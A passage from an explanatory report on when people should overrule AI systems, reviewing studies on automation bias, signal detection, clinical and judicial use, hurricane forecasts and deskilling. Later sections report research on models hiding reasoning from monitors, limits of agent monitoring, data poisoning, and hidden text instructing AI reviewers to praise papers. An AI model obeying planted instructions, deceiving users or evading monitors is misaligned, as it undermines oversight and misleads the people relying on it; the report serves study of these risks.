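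To notice such changes, an organisation has to keep collecting answers from whichever of the two isn't deciding. The machine can answer the unusual cases in the background at little expense. If the person also judges a random 5% of the routine cases, that adds 40 judgements per 1,000 cases. These extra answers need not affect any decision. Without them, the hospital may never learn that the person has become better at routine cases or that the machine has overtaken the person on unusual ones.

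Some cases, such as the first patients with a new disease, will fit none of the categories. The organisation then needs a fallback, which might be the person's judgement, the machine's answer, a tie-breaker or a safe default. So even an organisation that lets authority depend on the case has to choose among the other three views for cases it didn't foresee.

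## Whether people improve results when they overrule the machine

People who want a person to have the final say usually expect that person to catch some of the machine's mistakes, while those who would follow the more accurate machine expect the person to introduce more mistakes than they correct. Testing this requires scores for the person alone, the machine alone, and the person when shown the machine's answer. If people score higher with the machine than without it, the machine is helping them. To show that overruling helps, a study must also find that people using the machine score higher than the machine alone, and many studies leave out that comparison.

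### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and people using AI. They compared results across tasks with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. People using AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision.

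The average combines two opposite results. When people were more accurate than the AI, people using AI did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, involving a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One cited group of experiments found both patterns with the same set-up and an AI that was right 73% of the time. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI's own score.

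Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. If so, people overrule a machine well mainly on tasks where they least need its help.

The losses came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). Tasks such as writing or making images showed a gain (g = 0.19), but there were too few of them to rule out chance. Results varied widely between experiments, and the AI systems tested are now old. The comparison is also slightly unfair to people using AI, because it measures them against either the human alone or the AI alone, whichever scored better. Picking the winner after seeing both scores rewards luck as well as skill, and a hospital, for example, has to choose before it knows the results.

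### Lie detection and a quiz tournament

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), Loconte, Monaro and colleagues gave 373 people short accounts of events such as an operation or a car accident, some true and some false. Each account came with a lie detector's verdict, and participants gave their own on a slider from "lie" to "truth". The researchers scored the verdicts by the chance that a randomly chosen true account gets a higher truth rating than a randomly chosen false one. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

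A detector with a stated accuracy of 89% scored 0.90 on this measure, but people who saw its verdicts scored 0.76. Other participants, who saw a detector with a stated accuracy of 54%, scored 0.57 to the detector's 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance. So people made the good detector's results worse and didn't reliably improve the bad one's.

Nobody in the experiment judged the accounts without help. In earlier research, unaided people were about as accurate as guessing, so the good detector probably did help them. The detector was also fictitious. The researchers created its verdicts by reversing some of the correct answers to get the accuracy they wanted, so its mistakes didn't cluster in odd cases that a person might learn to recognise. But Loconte and colleagues cite an earlier study with a real detector that was right 69% of the time. When people could adjust or overrule its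 verdicts, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing.

People did far better in a quiz tournament that Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI, Take the Wheel*. Nine teams of experienced players, 23 people in all, chose AI teammates from a pool of 16. On some questions, the team agreed on its own answer, saw answers and explanations from two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen AI teammate's answers 59.4%, and the teams' final answers 81.7%. Always picking a correct AI answer when either system gave one would have scored 77.6%.

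One likely reason is that a quiz answer is easier to check than to think of. A player who couldn't name a painter may see at once that a suggested name fits the clues, but nothing in a stranger's story about a car accident confirms that it is true. The teams could also talk among themselves and compare two machines.

The question writers also helped by looking for questions on which people and machines would have different weaknesses. The AI systems ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far behind the best models of late 2026. A stronger AI would leave the players fewer mistakes to correct.

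On other questions in the tournament, the AI teammates could buzz in and answer by themselves, and a wrong answer could lose points and shut the team out of the question. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AI teammates on. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily and missed points the AI would have won.

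### Court files and fact-checking

If someone sued over a debt never responds, a US court can rule against them, which is called a default judgment. Court staff are supposed to check the creditor's paperwork first, but in Los Angeles they have about four minutes per case. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an AI assistant that checks seven legal requirements and cites the passage behind each answer. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review real files with or without it.

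The table gives the share of correct answers on each requirement. The last column, calculated from the number of defects in the files, shows how someone would score by approving everything unread.

| Requirement | Student alone | AI alone | Student with AI | Approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, within the time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% | 84% |
| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
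| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 91% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 97% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 91% |
| Average | 88% | 93% | 94% | 94% |

Students with the assistant were more accurate on every requirement than students without it, and about a quarter faster, which is good evidence that the assistant helps people. They also beat the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but only by one to three points. That difference could be chance, so it is weak evidence that people improve on the assistant.

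The answer key may also contain mistakes, which could account for a gap of one to three points. Other law students had labelled the files, and the researchers took a majority vote of three. Before that vote, pairs of labellers agreed on between 88% and 100% of cases, depending on the requirement.

The last column shows how misleading average accuracy can be when defects are rare. Approving everything scores as well as a student with the assistant, but it misses all 89 defects in the sample. The rates that Worledge and colleagues report imply that students with the assistant caught about 75 of them and students without it about 67. Those figures matter much more than the average to a debtor facing a judgment that the law doesn't allow.

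In the default-judgment study, students could overrule the assistant on anything. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead used people's answers only where the AI was least confident (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). They had people and an AI system check 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's replies. The AI judged 87.7% of them correctly, and the majority vote of several people 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the people's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

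Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the people could also see the evidence the AI had found, without its verdict. Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off for "least confident" using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. The evidence also stopped helping as people got better with practice. Still, the study shows that handing people the cases where a machine is least confident can work.

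### Doctors using language models

Ethan Goh and colleagues at Stanford University ran two randomised trials in which doctors used the language model GPT-4. In the first, published in 2024, 50 doctors worked through written diagnostic cases. The median score was 76% for those with GPT-4 and 74% for those with only their usual reference tools. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had GPT-4 therefore got little of the benefit they would have had from following it.

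In the second trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 92 doctors decided what to do next for patients in written cases, such as whether to start a treatment. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than doctors without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. The comparison with GPT-4 alone was imprecise, so doctors may have made the model's answers better or worse by several points.

Parsons and Rodman, the doctors who want clinicians to keep the choice of treatment, could take some comfort from the second trial, because doctors did not clearly make the model's recommendations worse. But written cases leave out most of what a doctor might know and a machine might not, such as that a patient looks frailer than the notes suggest. This makes them a poor test of the argument from private facts. GPT-4 also no longer represents current models well.

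In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a Kenyan company, reported on nearly 40,000 patient visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with an AI tool that warned them of possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it, according to doctors who reviewed the records. But the study didn't test what would have happened if the clinicians had always followed the tool, so it can't show whether overruling it helped.

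Better models may make useful overruling rarer. Campagner and colleagues analysed seven clinical studies and found what they call a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine leads people to correct it less often. This does little harm if the machine seldom errs, but it weakens the case for relying on people as a safeguard.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

When a US judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, an algorithm may estimate the risk of misconduct, such as missing a court hearing, and recommend release or detention, but the judge can overrule it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the other 10% did better in both accuracy and fairness. Most judges' decisions to overrule were no better than random.

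This result supports Dawes, Faust and Meehl's claim that experts find too many exceptions, but it also shows that some experts find real ones. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the better judges made more use of relevant facts the algorithm didn't have and reacted less strongly to striking events. A court could let only judges with a good record overrule the algorithm, but it would have to confirm that record on new cases, since some judges will look good by luck.

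If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody can observe whether that person would have come to court, so bail data can't show which of these detentions were unnecessary. Researchers can partly fill this gap when cases reach judges more or less at random. The people released by a lenient judge then show roughly how similar people detained by a strict judge would have behaved. The estimates still depend on assumptions about how alike those people are. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* bases its result on data from a single US city, starting in October 2016.

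Judges don't seem to use an algorithm better when they have more to lose. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied judges facing re-election. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow the algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants, but they soon returned to normal. Misconduct before trial hardly changed. This is evidence against the idea that people use a machine more wisely when they are accountable for the decision, at least when they are accountable to voters.

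### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts each storm's path and strength every six hours, up to five days ahead. Since 2025 its forecasters have had Google DeepMind's AI model among their tools. They can see the model's forecast and overrule it in the official one, and the agency later checks both against what the storm did.

Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecast Verification Report* that in 2025 DeepMind's model predicted the paths of Atlantic storms slightly better than the official forecasts up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it did better from two to five days ahead. The official forecasts were as good as or better than the model at predicting the strength of Atlantic storms.

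The model's lead in predicting storm paths grew in 2026. Up to 6 September, its five-day path forecasts across the Atlantic and Pacific beat the official ones by as much as 30%, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The model and the official forecasts were about equally accurate on storm strength.

So forecasters would usually have predicted a storm's path better by copying the model. They had a good excuse not to in 2025, because the model was new and nobody knew which of the many models would be best. That excuse is weaker after a second season. The National Weather Service's own figures for storm paths in 2025 don't support Hogsett's claim, in the agency's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, that the official forecast is more skilful than any single model.

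Even within a single storm, the best source can depend on what is being forecast. Before Hurricane Isaias struck Florida in October 2026, DeepMind's model correctly pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana. But the official forecast, which blends several models, predicted the storm's strength better, as Meszaros (2026) reported in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*.

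Forecasters may depart from the best model to keep the official forecast consistent, and Local 10 reports that the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy to do so. Models can shift sharply from one run to the next, and officials can't start, cancel and restart an evacuation every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average error, but its forecasts shifted back and forth while the official forecast moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, judged that the official forecast had settled on the right path sooner.

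Consistency is a reason not to publish each new run unaltered, but a computer could also smooth the forecast, for example by averaging the model's last few runs.

A better reason for keeping people in charge of the warning is that it involves more than the storm's path. The NHC issues warnings about 36 hours before dangerous winds or flooding from the sea are expected. Someone has to judge from the forecast which stretches of coast are in danger and tell the public what to expect. They also have to know each model's weaknesses. The European weather centre's AI model predicted paths well in 2025, but its forecasts of storm strength were worse than a simple estimate from past storms.

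Hogsett says that lives would be at greater risk without experts to do this work. That is plausible, but nobody has compared forecasters' warnings with warnings generated automatically from the same models. Even if Hogsett is right, forecasters wouldn't have to alter the path, because they could adopt DeepMind's path unchanged and still decide on the warning.

The 2026 record also covers less than it appears to, because the figures up to 6 September include no Atlantic hurricanes. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) reports that the Atlantic's only hurricane that year was Isaias, in October.

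Averages over a season can also hide the storms that matter most. Cangialosi and colleagues note that a few very large misses push up the NHC's average error. Rapid strengthening can leave a coast too little time to evacuate, and from 2023 to 2025 official forecasts predicted it better than the models in their study. Most of that record predates DeepMind's model, which arrived only in 2025. That year, according to Google DeepMind (2026), the model helped the NHC forecast Hurricane Melissa's rapid strengthening before the storm hit Jamaica.

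### What would settle the question

Most of these experiments put little at stake. Participants in the lie-detection study earned £1.80 each, and their wrong answers had no legal consequences. Real consequences might make people check more carefully, or make them overrule a machine to protect themselves. The law students had up to ten minutes per file, compared with about four in the real court, so they may have caught mistakes that busy staff would miss.

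Small experiments also can't measure rare disasters. Suppose that in 10,000 cases a machine makes 100 minor mistakes and one that kills a patient. Doctors who can overrule it make 150 minor mistakes but prevent the death. The machine is right more often (98.99% of cases against 98.5%), but most hospitals would prefer the doctors. It is just as possible for a doctor to cause a death by overruling a correct answer. A study needs about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing even one event that happens once in 10,000 cases. The lie-detection study collected about 3,700 judgements.

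A field trial could get much closer to an answer. Take a group of hospitals that use bleed-detection software. Radiologists would record their own reading of each scan before seeing the software's. When the two disagreed, the hospital would randomly assign the patient to one of three rules:

- the software's answer stands;
- the radiologist sees the software's answer and decides freely;
- the radiologist can overrule the software only for a written reason that a colleague can check.

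Every patient in a disputed case would have a second scan soon afterwards, whichever rule applied. This would limit the harm from a wrong answer and show who had been right. Doctors who didn't know which rule had applied would judge the results and would count deaths and disabilities separately from minor errors. An ethics committee would probably also insist on excluding disputes where one side was already known to be nearly always right.

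If the software were right in 69% of disputes, as in the 1,000 cases, the trial would need about 1,300 disputed cases under each rule to have a good chance of detecting an improvement to 74%. If disagreements arose in 26% of cases, that would require about 15,000 scans. Real disagreements over head scans are rarer, so the hospitals would need more scans, and many more again to compare deaths.

Hurricane forecasters could run a safer version without changing any warning. A computer could draw up warnings from DeepMind's model alone, and the NHC could keep them private until the season ended. It could then compare them with the official warnings on how much notice they gave, which places they missed and how many people would have been told to leave needlessly. With seasons as quiet as the Atlantic's in 2026, the comparison could take years.

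## Whether people can recognise a machine's mistakes

As the 1,000 cases showed, overruling a machine helps only if the person rejects its wrong answers much more readily than its right ones. That depends mainly on whether the person can recognise a mistake. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical doesn't help, because they then reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

### Willingness and ability

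Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate a reviewer's willingness to overrule a machine from their ability to spot its mistakes. In this theory, each of the machine's answers arouses some suspicion, and the reviewer overrules an answer when the suspicion passes a threshold. The more the reviewer trusts the machine, the higher the threshold. Ability is how much more suspicious the reviewer is of wrong answers than of right ones.

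The usual measure of ability, d′ ("d-prime"), compares H, the share of the machine's wrong answers that the person rejects, with F, the share of its right answers that the person rejects:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Someone with a d′ of 1 who rejects half of the right answers rejects 84% of the wrong ones. Someone with a d′ of 0 rejects right and wrong answers equally often.

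The table applies this to the 260 disagreements, in 80 of which the machine was wrong, and shows how many of all 1,000 answers end up right. The machine alone gets 900 right.

| Share of the machine's right answers rejected | d′ = 0 | d′ = 1 | d′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 898 | 908 | 935 |
| 10% | 890 | 913 | 943 |
| 30% | 870 | 901 | 920 |
| 50% | 850 | 877 | 888 |

A reviewer's willingness to accept the machine's answers matters, since even an able reviewer who rejects half of the right ones does worse than the machine. But someone with a d′ of 1 can't get much above 913 by becoming more or less trusting, while someone with a d′ of 2 can reach about 943.

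A reviewer who sees only the machine's answer cannot catch some mistakes, such as the invented bibliography entry mentioned earlier. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in a framework for overseeing AI, in which catching errors depends on the overseer's skill, but also on whether the errors are detectable and whether the overseer can act on them.

### How often people accept wrong answers

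In a 2023 experiment in the journal *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. This is strong evidence of automation bias, which experience only partly prevented. But nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so the experiment can't show exactly how many of the errors the suggestions caused.

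In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested people on questions about which a language model, GPT-5-mini, was least confident. The questions covered science, logic, long stories, factual searches and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. Some participants worked alone, while others first saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

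| | Without suggestions | With the model's two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% correct | 60.9% correct |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% correct | 24.6% correct |

People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, which is unlikely to be chance, and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, which could easily be chance. Overall, the two answers raised accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. The increase came mainly from people adopting correct answers they wouldn't have reached alone.

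People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. If rejecting a suggestion counts as overruling the model, their ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones (d′) was only about 0.5, where 0 is chance. They did slightly better than chance, but they accepted most suggestions whether right or wrong.

The participants were laypeople, only 46 of them saw the two answers, and GPT-5-mini is far behind current models. The difference between the two gains is 12 points, with a margin of error of roughly 14, so the experiment doesn't firmly establish that the suggestions helped less when the model was wrong.

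Whether people caught a mistake depended partly on how hard it was to check. Xu and colleagues found that people could often correct a suggestion that was nearly right. On tedious problems, such as long chains of "and", "or" and "not", some people used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut, though careful people working alone had solved them. The kind of mistake also mattered. When an assistant had a hidden aim, people noticed it coaxing a user for a researcher's email address, which the model missed, but they overlooked suspicious links disguised as study materials, which the model detected.

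### Explanations and stated confidence

An explanation gives the reviewer something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on tutoring decisions. When the AI gave a wrong answer without explaining it, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 76%. When it added written reasoning, these figures rose to 75% and 80%. Highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect.

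Showing the AI's written reasoning also seems to have removed much of the benefit of expertise. The tutors did significantly better than the public when they saw only the AI's answer, but not when they saw its reasoning as well.

A machine's stated confidence can help people recognise its mistakes if that confidence is lower when the machine is wrong. In a 2024 experiment on medical questions, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that people agreed with a search engine's AI answers less often, and answered more accurately themselves, when the AI's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Less personal wording had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

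But a machine's confidence doesn't always indicate whether it is right. Xu and colleagues measured how well GPT-5-mini's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, using the same scale as the lie-detection study, where 0.5 is guessing. The score was about 0.8 on the low-confidence questions as a whole, but about 0.5 on a larger set of deception questions, so the model's confidence wouldn't have helped a reviewer looking for deceptive behaviour. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure isn't a dependable test either, because models sometimes abandon correct answers when challenged.

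### Visible reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readers notice flaws in these steps. The researchers introduced one of three errors into sound chains of thought about moral situations: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Each of 800 people read one chain, flawed or sound, and said whether it contained an error.

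| Planted error | Share of readers who reported an error | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 39% | 0.7 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 1.5 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 1.4 |
| None | 15.5% | – |

The d′ values, calculated from the reported percentages, show that readers had some ability to spot all three errors but were much worse at noticing omissions. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in the reasoning of the six models that Park and colleagues examined. AI checkers had the same weakness, so adding one to a human reviewer may not help much with omissions. Someone trying to bias a machine's advice could exploit this by leaving things out.

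When a chain of reasoning used confident words such as "clearly", the odds that a reader reported an error fell by about 39%. This estimate combines sound and flawed chains, so confident wording may make people less willing to report errors without making them worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound.

People's trust in the system closely followed whether they agreed with its verdict. Asking reviewers how much they trust a machine is therefore a poor way to find out whether they are checking it.

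The experiment used moral questions, which often have no agreed answer, and Park and colleagues consider it a worst case for careful reading. But they also asked people directly whether the text contained an error, and someone reading the same text to get a job done might notice less.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that companies should stop presenting a model's reasoning to users as an explanation. Written steps resemble human thought, so users may take the model for a competent reasoner and defer to it. The steps also may not match the process that produced the answer. The argument is conceptual, but *AI Knows Best?* gives it some experimental support. Visible reasoning can still expose some faults, as readers in Park's experiment caught about two-thirds of the contradictions and inventions. But nobody in that experiment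 judged the verdicts without seeing the reasoning, so we can't tell whether people would have done better without it.

Reviewers may have less reasoning to read in future. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote out no working when it solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take about six minutes.

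AI models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their steps. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this as one of several changes that make AI systems harder to oversee. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of these changes are happening faster than its researchers expected. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), suggests the trend will continue, because it found that models get better at solving problems without written steps as they get better at predicting text. If it does, reviewers will need evidence from outside the model, such as a source they can open or a calculation they can repeat.

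### Time and attention

The Patriot is a US air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can fire automatically or with an operator's approval. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen.

Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, based on its flight path. The jet's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, probably wasn't working. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats and included little on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

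On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust its software. The task force recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system.

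The operators had some reason to trust the Patriot, because it had performed well against real Iraqi missiles. But friendly flights vastly outnumbered those missiles, so even a rare error matters. Suppose a system tracks 40,000 friendly flights and 10 enemy missiles. If it recognises every missile and mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, four of its 14 missile alarms will be for friendly aircraft.

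Making the Patriot operators more sceptical would have been dangerous on its own, since a crew that hesitates over a real missile may die. The operators needed a better way to tell a jet from a missile, such as working identification equipment or a link to other units' radar.

Even without a deadline, reviewers may have more to check than they can read. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) use Anthropic's published figures in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* to describe how the company checks its own AI agents. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of the agents' work each week. AI systems filter and summarise these flags, and people then review about 50 of the records. At five minutes each, reviewing every flagged record would take about 8,300 hours a week, the work of more than 200 full-time staff. People may judge the 50 records well, but they can't catch mistakes in records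 that the filter has discarded.

### Loss of skill

Bainbridge worried that using a machine weakens the skill needed to check it. The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can mark suspected growths on the screen. In a study published in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

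The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the change and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. That is a drop of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. But the examinations were not assigned at random, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have fallen for another reason, such as the season.

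A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with the software, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
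|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from where it had started.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using the software in their other examinations. Any loss of skill might disappear once doctors stop using the software. That would be of little help to a hospital that uses it every day and needs its doctors to cope when it fails.

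The Norwegian result is also less reassuring than it looks. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Several of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and patients in that phase were more likely to have symptoms.

Both studies measured whether doctors could find growths without the software, but not whether they noticed growths that the software missed while it was running. A human check on the software depends on the second skill. A doctor who gets worse at finding growths unaided would probably also get worse at noticing the software's misses, but researchers would have to test this directly.

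### Measuring the ability with planted errors

An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch a machine's mistakes by planting known errors among the cases they review. A hospital could mix old head scans into a radiologist's reading list, some with a wrong answer that the software had given. It would record how many wrong answers the radiologist rejected and how many right ones. It needs the second number because a radiologist who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Using old scans and removing the results from the system afterwards would keep the test from affecting any patient's care.

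Airports already test their screeners in a similar way. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, records whether the screener reacts, and then reveals that the weapon was not in the bag. This tests how well screeners search, but the same method would work for people who review AI.

Planted errors have to resemble real ones, because reviewers who did well on planted contradictions could still miss the omissions that models make more often. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists experiments that gave people wrong AI answers on tasks ranging from mazes to medical searches. The results aren't directly comparable, because some experiments measured whether people accepted the wrong answer and others measured whether their final decision was accurate.

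The number of planted errors also affects how well reviewers do. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Later work attributed most of this effect to people becoming readier to answer "nothing there" when targets are rare. A test with many planted errors would therefore overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes in ordinary work, where a good machine is seldom wrong.

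Keeping planted errors rare makes the test slow. If a radiologist reads 50 scans a day and one in 100 has a planted error, collecting 50 errors takes 100 working days, and 50 errors still give only a rough estimate. Pooling results across a department would give a useful answer sooner, though not about any one radiologist.

### What training and interface changes have achieved

Attempts to improve people's use of AI have had mixed results. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven reported that a change such as adding explanations improved reliance, five reported that it worsened reliance, and six reported no clear effect. Twenty of the experiments used novices, so they are weak evidence of how trained professionals would respond.

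*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies into those that help users understand the AI, through explanations or confidence ratings, and those that make users consider the evidence for themselves. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested the second approach in 2021 with advice on healthier meals. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion only after they had made their own choice, asked for the suggestion or waited. These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who simply saw the AI's answer with an explanation. They also disliked the designs that worked best, so an employer who goes by user satisfaction might remove those designs.

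Another option is to show people the evidence without the verdict. This helped in the Google DeepMind study of chatbot sentences, perhaps because people could check the evidence but had no answer to copy.

Training can help if it includes the machine's failures. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained people to run a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. People who had seen the aid make wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than people who had only been warned that it might fail. But even those who had seen it fail didn't check everything they needed to.

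Correcting people's mistakes for them seems to teach them less. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI system made people less likely to believe false claims, but gave them no lasting skill at spotting new ones unaided. A hospital that wants its radiologists to catch the software's mistakes should therefore have them practise on scans the software got wrong, and later test them on new scans.

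## What changes when someone may have tampered with the machine

A machine's track record comes from cases that nobody chose to make it fail, whereas an attacker can choose the case, the moment and the kind of error. Software that misreads one head scan in 1,000 has an excellent record, but someone who knows how to trigger that error can do so for a patient they choose.

Safety engineering has the same weakness. *Safety vs. Security* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2019) points out that aviation's safety-oriented design deals with random failures, not deliberate attempts to subvert a system. A second sensor makes an aircraft much safer because two sensors rarely fail together by chance, but an attacker may be able to make both fail at once.

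### Four ways to tamper with a machine

An attacker can alter what the machine sees. In 2025 Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested whether altered road signs would fool the sign-reading systems in cars on sale. Some alterations worked every time against certain functions, but most did much worse than expected from laboratory tests. One likely reason is that many of these systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it.

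Altered inputs can fool the person as well. In 2019 Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues used AI to add tumours to lung CT scans or remove them. Three radiologists who didn't know about the changes diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with an added tumour, and called the patient healthy in 94% of those with a tumour removed. The changes fooled a cancer-screening program every time. Even after a warning, the radiologists accepted 60% of the added tumours as real and failed to notice 87% of the removals.

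An attacker can also poison the data a machine learns from. In a simulated attack published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Daniel Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a language model's training text with medical misinformation. The model then made harmful medical errors more often but scored as well as an untampered model on the usual medical tests. A hospital that chose its software by those scores would have had no reason to reject the poisoned model.

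An attacker can also hide instructions in a document that an AI system reads. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* reported that 17 research papers contained concealed text telling AI reviewers to praise them. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) studied a subtler version, in which a provider's content steers an AI agent that is helping someone choose. Every option the agent promoted met the user's main requirements, so a user would have no obvious mistake to notice. Even when the influence didn't change the final choice, it could persist in how the agent answered the user's doubts. The users were simulated, so the experiment can't show how often real people would be swayed.

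The last route is to send a sensor false signals that imitate real ones. Aviation has the best-documented recent cases.

### The 1,000 cases under attack

Suppose someone attacks 20 of the 1,000 cases from earlier, and the machine gets all 20 wrong. An ordinary error does one unit of harm, and each of these errors does 100. The person is still right 80% of the time, whether or not a case was attacked.

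In the 980 ordinary cases, there are about 78 disagreements in which the machine is wrong and 176 in which the person is wrong. In the attacked cases, they disagree 16 times, and the machine is wrong every time. The errors in disagreements therefore cost:

following the machine: 78.4 + (16 × 100) = 1,678 units

following the person: 176.4 + 0 = 176 units

In the other four attacked cases both are wrong, which costs 400 units whichever of them prevails.

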